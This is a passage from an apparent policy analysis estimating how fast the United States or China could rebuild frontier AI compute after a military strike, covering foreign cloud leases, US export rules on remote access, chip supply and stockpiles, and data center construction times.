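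*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples of such leases. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. Those B200s have the same total peak speed as about 34,000 H100s. Tencent reportedly also had a lease with Oracle for 100,000 chips over five years, but Oracle cancelled it in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

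An allied government could lend capacity, but few governments own much. JUPITER, a German machine that was Europe's fastest public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. To provide more, an ally would have to persuade or order private cloud companies to move their customers. No government is known to have lent another a cluster of frontier size, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. An agreement made in peacetime would help. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends that the United States enlist Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners in frontier AI.

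Finally, a state can rent in secret through a front company in a third country, which signs the lease and passes on the access. Tan describes how the real customer can hide behind shell companies, disguise its internet address and split a training run among several data centers. The best-known suspected intermediary is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. According to ChinaTalk, Megaspeed at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, enough for about 55,000 H100s at 800 per megawatt. A front company with no business history would struggle to get a lease that size, so a state would need to set one up well before a strike.

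| Route | Likely time to a usable cluster | Largest known block |
|---|---|---|
| Own site abroad | Days to weeks if it is already running | For China, a failed request for 1.12 million H200s |
| Commercial lease | Weeks if chips are free; otherwise at least 3–6 months after installation | 15,000 B200s in one signed deal; 100,000 chips in a cancelled one |
| Loan from an ally | Weeks to months, with no precedent | None of frontier size |
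| Covert lease | Weeks to months with a front company in place | Room for about 55,000 H100s, planned |

Tenants may hold bigger blocks of compute than these contracts suggest. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94 percent of the tracked overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. The three Johor sites must therefore average more than 200,000 each, although how much each tenant uses is not public.

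### What Chinese companies already rent

Chinese companies use these sites for frontier work. Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot reports that companies moved steadily to leased foreign clusters after April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by former OpenAI employee Will DePue that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The United States bars sales of those chips to China, so the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them.

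Estimates of how much compute China rents abroad vary widely because cloud providers don't publish it. In May 2026 King put it between 670,000 H100 equivalents, based on reported deals, and 9 million, which is all the compute she thought anyone could rent commercially. She considers the lower figure closer to the truth. ChinaTalk's November model gives about 1.2 million, or a third of the compute that China can use to train frontier models. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total compute, but they sit in much larger clusters than its domestic chips. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

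Some people doubt that Chinese laboratories can use all of this compute for large training runs. In an exchange on ChinaTalk, one side cited the network lag between China and foreign data centers, and the other cited Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad. The lag is probably a minor problem, since the chips in a training run exchange data with one another, not with the researchers. The data restrictions could matter more, particularly for a company that trains on its customers' conversations.

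The growth in Johor and Batam also indicates how fast foreign capacity can arrive. The sites added 700,000 H100 equivalents in about ten months, or some 70,000 a month. At that pace, a state could replace a lost cluster of 100,000 H100s in six weeks, but would need almost three years to replace 2.4 million. The sites grew in peacetime, under contracts that companies had signed earlier, and depended on American chips.

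### The US rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy. BIS had advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced an interim rule that ends this for large foreign clusters. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

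The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms restrictions more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The formal limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 15,800.

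Dividing the work among many sites would not help much. Getting 100,000 H100s without a license would require more than 130 data centers. The limit also covers what the rule calls linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A training run spread over 130 sites would probably fit that description, even with a method such as DiLoCo, in which sites rarely exchange data.

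Several other provisions would affect a state looking for chips in a hurry:

- The rule reaches chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center needs permission if it later starts giving restricted customers this much access, directly or through an intermediary.
- Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.
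- Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, unless they are for companies with US headquarters and the exporter reports the shipments.
- BIS may act against countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions and trade blacklisting among the possible measures.

The rule has gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. ChinaTalk says this could become a large loophole, because the company that runs the two biggest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance. It also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent compute, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

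Its legal basis is also uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. BIS claims that a 2023 rule already banned the rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive.

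ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule will delay China's frontier compute by just over a month for each additional tenth of China's rented compute that it stops. The six months in the article's title therefore implies that the rule stops about half. In a war, the legal doubts would matter less. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, and one that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has good reason to do so when the US government asks. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has already said it will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

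### What each country could count on

ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has frontier-usable compute equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s at home and 1.2 million abroad. The table assumes that a strike destroys 90 percent of the domestic compute. The last column also assumes that compute had been doubling every six months.

| Foreign hosts | Compute left (H100 equivalents) | Share of former compute | When China last had this much |
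|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving China | 1.44 million | 40 percent | 8 months earlier |
| Cut China off | 0.24 million | 7 percent | Almost 2 years earlier |

The setback to China's compute from the strike would thus vary by more than 15 months depending on what the hosts decided. Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export, so China could not easily use its own chips in foreign data centers instead. If the United States carried out the strike or sided with the attacker, China should expect to lose most of the openly rented compute within days and keep only what it had hidden well.

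Nobody could cut the United States off from American chips, and its cloud companies have sites all over the world, but its largest clusters are at home. If three-quarters of the 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were in the United States, about four million were elsewhere (some of them in China), more than twice what OpenAI had at the time. But much foreign capacity is spread across scattered sites that serve nearby users, so an American laboratory would find plenty of chips for inference and experiments but few clusters big enough for its largest training run.

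A state could move ordinary customer services abroad and keep its remaining home clusters for training. A laboratory that used 40 percent of its compute for customers could free much of that without sending any secret model out of the country. Chinese developers could do this especially easily with their open-weight models, because foreign companies can already run them.

### Whether a host would take the risk

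A neutral country would probably not break international law by letting its companies rent chips to a state at war. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war does not require a neutral state to stop warring states from using telegraph and telephone lines on its territory, as long as it treats both sides alike. Lawyers have not settled whether training a model for a warring state is more like carrying its messages or hosting its military equipment.

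Political pressure would probably matter more than the law. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether companies broke local rules by sending chips onward, and Singapore's police joined US agents in checking Megaspeed's sites. Oracle gave up its Tencent lease before the new rule existed. But hosts also earn money from Chinese tenants, and China can retaliate. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs, and that it responded to an earlier US measure by limiting rare earth exports.

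Hosts would also have to consider whether their data centers might become targets. Iranian state media claimed that Iran hit Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings. An attacker that has destroyed a rival's clusters might also see a replacement in a third country as a target. The risk that a strike could widen the war gives some protection to a site in Japan or Britain, but would give less to one in a small state without strong allies.

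Even a willing host may have no free chips. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI had outages and were raising prices in April. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* says any credible provider with working racks can expect to find buyers, and Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's future capacity for five to seven years. If 2 percent of the 9 million H100 equivalents in King's upper estimate were idle, a state could find 180,000, but they would be in small lots spread across many providers. To get a large cluster quickly, it would have to pay existing tenants to leave or have the host government remove them.

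Using compute abroad also carries security risks, because a training run puts the weights in the memory of the host's machines. Brookings warns of theft, of local laws that could force a company to disclose data, and of the influence a host gains once a program depends on it. Tan notes that US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. A developer following the strictest security standards might refuse to put its best model in any foreign data center, even an ally's, unless it had prepared a guarded site there in advance.

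### The stalled campus in the UAE

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Egan reports that the deal would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of the campus, enough to power about 800,000 H100s. Such a site would have given the United States a foreign cluster large enough for frontier training, far from most of its own data centers.

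In September 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the plans had stalled and nobody had signed a lease. The war with Iran is an obvious reason for caution, and UAE officials are considering underground data centers. But the war can explain only part of the delay, because the lease had already gone unsigned for nine months when it began. US policy has also become more complicated. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule began requiring a license for chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve only pre-approved companies.

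The war has made a site in the Gulf less valuable as a backup, although other AI projects in the region have continued. The campus would be far from a war between the United States and China in the Pacific, but within range of Iranian drones and missiles. A conflict involving both China and Iran could threaten American clusters at home and in the Gulf at the same time.

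## Replacing the chips

A state that cannot rent enough compute abroad has to find new chips. Some are finished and waiting to be installed, some are on order, and factories will make others later. Finished chips can reach a new owner within days, but chips ordered after the strike won't arrive for months.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100 equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The unit measures peak speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. It therefore overstates how useful Huawei's chips are relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is less mature.

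### American supply

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, but only about 16 million were running. The gap of four million comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips start running three months after their sale, not from a count of chips in warehouses. The think tank IFP estimates that roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so about three million of the chips not yet running were probably there or on their way.

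The number of chips waiting to be installed should be different now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, or 1.9 million a month. If three-quarters go to the United States and take three months to install, about 4.3 million are waiting there at any time. But *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers got its newest systems running in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. With a one-month wait, the number falls to 1.4 million. Some of these chips will already be at the sites where they are due to be installed, and a strike on those sites could destroy them too.

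Nvidia does not publish its orders by country. The nearest public figure is the $390 billion it had committed to its suppliers by late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It expects $69 billion of this to fall due by the end of January and $203 billion in the following fiscal year. The money pays for memory, packaging and other parts over several years, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips.

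### Chinese supply

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had the use of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these were rented abroad. The rest show where China has found its chips until now:

| Origin of the chips inside China | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
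| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 |

Half of the compute inside the country therefore came from foreign companies, and China could not count on getting it from them again.

China's largest known stock of finished chips is in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s are waiting there because Beijing, which wants to limit its reliance on US technology, has not approved large imports. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as similar to the H100 but with more memory bandwidth, so the stock amounts to about 600,000 H100 equivalents. Since Hong Kong is Chinese territory, Beijing could bring the chips to the mainland within days of a strike, even if Washington objected. It is unclear who owns them. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia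 had about 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, and some of those may be the same chips.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also have on order more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with US export rules. The larger RTX Pro 6000 is about half as fast as an H100. If the 5500 is no faster, three million cards amount to at most 1.5 million H100 equivalents. They are also better suited to inference than to training.

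Huawei makes most of the new AI chips produced in China. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, the national total would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, or about 92,000 a month.

Smuggling is another source of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade the authorities and journalists have detected. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, an average of 40,000 a month. ChinaTalk's estimate for that year is 312,000.

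| Source | United States (H100 equivalents) | China (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for installation | 1.4 to 4.3 million, inferred from installation times | About 600,000 in Hong Kong; no public count for the mainland |
| On order | No public count | At most 1.5 million, in graphics cards |
| New supply per month | 1.4 million, from Nvidia alone | 92,000 from Chinese chipmakers and 40,000 smuggled, if smuggling continues at the 2025 rate |

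### Replacing one cluster

Suppose that each country loses a cluster the size of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

xAI, which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI, had about 4 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it receives 4 percent of Nvidia's output, it gets 77,000 H100 equivalents a month. How China's new chips are divided among its laboratories is not public, so the table assumes that the Chinese owner normally receives 10 percent of the country's supply.

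| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply per month | 1.9 million (Nvidia's world output) | 132,000 |
| Owner's normal share per month | 77,000 | 13,000 |
| Time to replace the cluster at the normal share | 3.9 months | 23 months |
| Time with priority over all other buyers | 5 days | 2.3 months |

How quickly a project could replace its chips depends most on its priority in Nvidia's queue. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to put one project first. Even if foreign customers kept their quarter of Nvidia's output, the project would have its chips in about six days, though installing them would take longer.

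China could replace the whole cluster at once, rather than in 2.3 months, by releasing half of the Hong Kong stock. Otherwise, the 2.3-month estimate is optimistic. Half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are the Ascend 950PR, which is designed for one stage of inference. If the lost cluster ran on Nvidia chips, the laboratory would also need months to adapt its software to Huawei's chips. If a war ended the smuggling, replacing the cluster would take 3.3 months, even with priority over all other buyers.

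Giving one project priority changes who gets the chips but not how many there are. The 300,000 H100 equivalents it receives would have gone to someone else, so the country as a whole stays 300,000 short of its old plan until chipmakers produce more than they had intended.

A much larger loss would leave fewer other buyers to take chips from. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. When a stock doubles every seven months, it equals about ten months of deliveries at the current rate:

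Stock ÷ monthly deliveries = doubling time ÷ ln 2 = 7 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 10 months

If American compute grows at the world rate, the United States could replace a 90 percent loss with nine months of deliveries, or in six and a half months if deliveries kept growing as planned. China can use roughly 2.4 million H100 equivalents at home for frontier training. Replacing 90 percent of them, or 2.16 million, at 132,000 a month would take over 16 months, or about 12 if China also used the whole Hong Kong stock. These estimates cover only the time needed to regain the old quantity of chips, not the time needed to get back on the old schedule.

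### Why more money would not bring chips sooner

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Manufacturers join the two on a shared base with thousands of tiny wires, a step called advanced packaging. The number of AI chips they can make is limited by whichever is scarcest: processors, memory or packaging.

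All three were scarce in 2026. IFP reports that orders far exceeded what suppliers could make and that some customers offered twice the normal price. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had risen mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory. Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip.

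Nvidia is paying to expand packaging as well. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and another that will raise one supplier's capacity for the base layers of Nvidia's chips to more than 3.5 times its current level. These investments will help a state that loses its compute after the new lines open. A state that loses it earlier can outbid other buyers but cannot make the lines open much sooner.

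A Huawei Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of work on the silicon wafer to the finished package, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The processors are made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Similar chips take about three months at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. So for roughly the first three months after the strike in the American case, and eight in the Chinese one, a government could only redistribute chips that were already in production.

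All these estimates assume that the chip factories keep working. If losing factories cut Nvidia's output by 90 percent, replacing the 300,000 H100 equivalents would take seven weeks with priority over all other buyers, and more than three years at xAI's normal share. The United States would then depend heavily on chips that were finished but not yet installed. Losing TSMC would do less direct harm to China's own production, which relies on SMIC, but would leave fewer Nvidia chips to smuggle.

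### What limits China

Export licenses are one limit on replacing lost chips. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, the chips had to pass tests in the United States, and chips that passed through the United States faced a 25 percent tariff.

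Few H200s reached China. By May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this chip family to China in the quarter that ended in October, enough for at most about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 price ServerNews had reported. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia then ended the shipments without explaining why. A Chinese plan to recover by ordering American chips would therefore depend on two governments and on Nvidia, which had already stopped selling them.

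The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's own production of AI chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making the Huawei AI chips in its main forecast would take no more than 20,000 wafers a month, so SMIC could make many more processors than Huawei can supply with HBM.

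Huawei has filled the gap with foreign parts. It bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* reported an estimate in 2025 that the resulting stock of processors would last nine months. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of those stacks in 2026.

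| Huawei chips expected in 2026 | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, with help from HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The two versions of the 950 are each about half as fast as an H100. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2026 would therefore have been about 41,000 H100 equivalents a month instead of 73,000. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly, and may start work on 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about a million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. The worst time for China to suffer a strike might be 2027, after the stock of foreign memory had run out and before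 Chinese factories could fully replace it.

More smuggling could help, but the trade is already short of chips. CNA reports that the mainland price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled within a year, to more than six million yuan ($900,000) by late October. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, many sellers in 2024 handled only dozens of chips a month. Front companies have moved larger amounts, and the biggest alleged scheme involved about 141,000 H100 equivalents, though some may not have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reports that universities and research institutions also acquire chips directly. A state could support these networks after a strike, but US investigators would be watching for that.

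### Keeping a reserve

A government could prepare by stockpiling chips. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000. ChinaTalk counts the closely related B200 as 2.5 H100 equivalents. If the same figure holds for the B300, a reserve of 300,000 H100 equivalents would take 120,000 chips and cost $4.8 billion, excluding servers and network equipment. A large state could afford that amount, which is a little over 2 percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

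The greater difficulty is that stored chips lose their importance quickly. If a country's compute grows 3.3 times a year and its reserve stays the same:

| Age of the reserve | Reserve as a share of the country's compute |
|---|---|
| New | 10 percent |
| 1 year | 3 percent |
| 2 years | 0.9 percent |
| 3 years | 0.3 percent |

Older chips also do less work with the same electricity, which may be scarce after a strike. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell.

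A government could avoid most of this loss by rotating the stock, for example by having owners store every new chip for a month before installing it. With compute doubling every seven months, one month's deliveries equal about a tenth of the compute in operation. The reserve would stay at about that size, and its chips would never be more than a month old, but the AI effort would run a month behind where it could have been. After a strike that destroyed 90 percent of the installed chips, the reserve would double the remaining compute, provided it was stored far from the clusters and there was somewhere to run it.

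Companies would not accept that month voluntarily, because idle chips earn nothing. A cheaper option for the United States is a legal plan for redirecting uninstalled chips in an emergency. Between one and four million H100 equivalents are probably waiting for installation anyway, and the plan would cost almost nothing until the government used it. A reserve would be more useful to China, which receives far fewer new chips. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal four and a half months of China's entire supply, although they are there because of a trade dispute and not as part of any known plan.

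A state could also store parts in advance. Huawei's large stockpile of memory supported production for about two years after the US controls began. But much of the memory was an older type that does not fit the 950DT, so Huawei had to keep making the older 910C to use it.

A government with a reserve of chips would have good reason to keep it secret, because an attacker that knew its location could target it. Public records therefore cannot show whether any state has one. An outside analyst could look for indirect signs, such as a country consistently buying more chips than its data centers have the power to run, but a shortage of electricity would produce the same pattern.

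## Building and powering new data centers

Replacement chips need a building with electricity and cooling. A state that has lost its largest clusters may find some room in its surviving data centers, but it will probably have to build new ones too. Construction times vary widely. xAI had 139 megawatts (MW) of AI hardware running in Memphis about four months after work began, while Huawei took 20 months to open a 42 MW building in Inner Mongolia.

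### From an empty site to a training run

The builder secures land and permits, then arranges electricity from the grid, on-site generators, or both. Contractors put up the building shell and install pipes, cooling machinery, transformers and backup power. Technicians then bring in and connect the racks of chips. Finally, engineers test the cluster under load.

| Step | Usual time | When it can start |
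|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Weeks to more than a year | At once |
| Grid connection | 1–2 years of review, then construction; about ten years with a new transmission line | Once the builder has chosen a site |
| On-site gas generators | About 13 months from the first order | Before or during work on the shell |
| Shell | About 6 months for the first building | After land clearing |
| Cooling, electrical equipment, racks and network | About 5 months from finished roof to first operation | Hall by hall; orders go out much earlier |
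| Testing | Weeks to 3 months | As each hall gets power |

The times for the shell and generators come from Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that land clearing began in June 2024. That December, Crusoe finished the first shell and ordered ten gas turbines, and in January 2026 it completed 360 MW of generating capacity. The five months for fitting out a building is Epoch AI's standard assumption when it has no better evidence. The review time for grid connections is a target set by PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia and Pennsylvania, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). The ten years for a transmission line comes from *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

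Most of these steps can overlap. A factory can build the turbines while crews pour the foundations, and one hall can operate while the next is still under construction. But nobody can test a cluster without power and cooling, so a delay to either delays testing and every step after it. Factory-built parts also save time. Giga, which sells them, says conventional construction takes 18 months or more because crews install and test everything in sequence on site. Giga's alternative is a 45-foot unit tested at the factory before delivery.

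### How xAI built its first cluster in four months

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work on xAI's Memphis site to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 Nvidia H100s to 2 September, 131 days later. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days and says others had told the company to expect 24 months.

xAI avoided the slowest steps. It used an empty Electrolux factory, so it did not have to put up a shell. It also started without waiting for a full grid connection. Cleanview reports that the cluster powered up four months after the first mobile generators arrived, and that by May 2025 the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150. xAI may also have started running gas turbines before it had permits for them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

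xAI later had to replace some of its temporary equipment. In September 2025 the site's capacity fell from 340 to 268 MW while xAI was removing chillers and adding large cooling towers, and capacity did not recover until November. xAI says it doubled the cluster in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the doubled capacity to February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips. xAI may have counted from a different starting point, or counted chips before all of them were running.

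### How other sites compare

The table gives IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware. A site's total power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as much because of cooling and electrical losses.

| Site | Work began | First large block | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024, in an existing factory | 139 MW after 4 months | 278 MW after 10 months, 340 MW after 15 |
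| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025, beside an existing building | 239 MW after 8 months | 490 MW after 13 months, 946 MW after 15½ |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024, on open land | About 200 MW after 16 months | 824 MW within 30 months |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023, on open land | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months |

xAI built quickly again with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, on the site of a former power plant that still had high-voltage lines. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites analysts at SemiAnalysis, who counted six months to the first 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters. They thought xAI could reach a gigawatt three months later, but it took about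 eight. Epoch AI's general database lists a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW, but its power estimates are often off by a third.

Abilene is more typical of a fast project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first racks to June 2025 and says the first building was fully operational in late September. Other sites take much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American campuses needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

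Even forecasts made a few months ahead can be too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to reach a gigawatt of total power by July 2026. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have reached a gigawatt, and Abilene has about that much. Meta's Prometheus has 676 MW of IT power, which is less than a gigawatt in total even at the highest usual ratio of total power to IT power. Microsoft's campus near Atlanta has less than Prometheus.

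Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* finds that buildings at that site have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. That is slower than Memphis, but Chinese builders may be able to work faster, since a company short of chips has little reason to hurry. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects that another campus in Inner Mongolia will grow from 221 to 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027.

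China also has to build more for the same amount of compute. xAI's Colossus 2 provides about 1,175 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Ulanqab, which uses Huawei chips, provides about 560. To house 300,000 H100 equivalents, China would need roughly 540 megawatts where xAI would need 255. But China has a bigger grid. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 5 percent of average American power generation but only 2.5 percent of China's.

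### What a wartime government could speed up

An estimated 60 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, according to the American Security Project, which calls power the main constraint. A government could find enough electricity for one cluster by diverting it from other users, but the difficulty is delivering it to a particular building. A site with 300 MW of IT power needs about 400 MW in total, which is less than a thousandth of average American generation and about as much as a large aluminum smelter uses. The destroyed clusters would also have stopped drawing power, freeing generation for the new one.

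| Obstacle | What the government could do | What would still take years |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Waive them or overrule local opposition | Nothing physical, though courts and state officials might resist |
| Grid connection | Use the connection of a factory or power plant | A new long-distance transmission line |
| Gas turbines | Take units ordered by other buyers, and move mobile ones | More factory capacity |
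| Transformers | Use spares or take them from idle plants | Large new units made to order |
| Skilled crews | Move them from other projects | Training many more electricians |

Large transformers lower the voltage of a transmission line to a level that a data center can use. Manufacturers make them for particular voltages and sites, so a spare may not fit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the United States at about 128 weeks in 2025. A government can have its order put first, but the factory still has to build the transformer, and a carrier has to move a load that can weigh hundreds of tons.

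Turbine supply is a little more flexible. The backlog for new gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, but Crusoe got its plant running 13 months after its first order. It used smaller turbines based on aircraft engines, which are quicker to install than the large turbines in most gas power plants. Rented generators on trailers, like xAI's, are even quicker to install. All of these need fuel, so they would not help a site far from a large gas pipeline.

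US air pollution rules limit how long backup diesel generators can run, and a gigawatt-scale set could reach the limit within hours. A government could suspend the rules, but a 300 MW site running only on diesel would burn roughly 2.5 million liters a day, enough to fill about 70 tanker trucks.

American law would slow some of these measures. The American Security Project says that states control local power networks and zoning, and that federal law cannot impose deadlines on their decisions. It expects recent federal reforms to do little to shorten connection queues over the next one to three years. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5927, would extend Defense Production Act powers to designated AI projects. The Federal Power Act already lets the energy secretary order temporary grid connections and deliveries of electricity during a war or an emergency. China's central government would face fewer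 legal obstacles but would still have to wait for the equipment.

Labor becomes scarce when many sites must be rebuilt at once. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025. At the same ratio of workers to megawatts, rebuilding five gigawatts at Abilene's pace would take about 18,000 people, and doing it in half the time might take twice as many. The government could move workers from other construction projects, but training electricians to work on high-voltage equipment takes years.

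The best sites would be those that already have power. Epoch AI describes a planned Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, in a factory with a working substation and room for at most about 300 MW. The town has banned any more data centers, though a wartime government might try to override the ban. Projects that stalled for lack of power are also useful, because the shell and some of the equipment may be ready. Where there is no building, a light structure can go up quickly. SynMax, which monitors construction sites, recorded one project that went from land clearing to its first structures in eight weeks, and Meta has put AI chips in tents in Ohio. But Meta's 11 projects in SynMax's data were slower than the industry average, so a company that builds quickly at one site may not be able to do so everywhere.

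### Building to survive another strike

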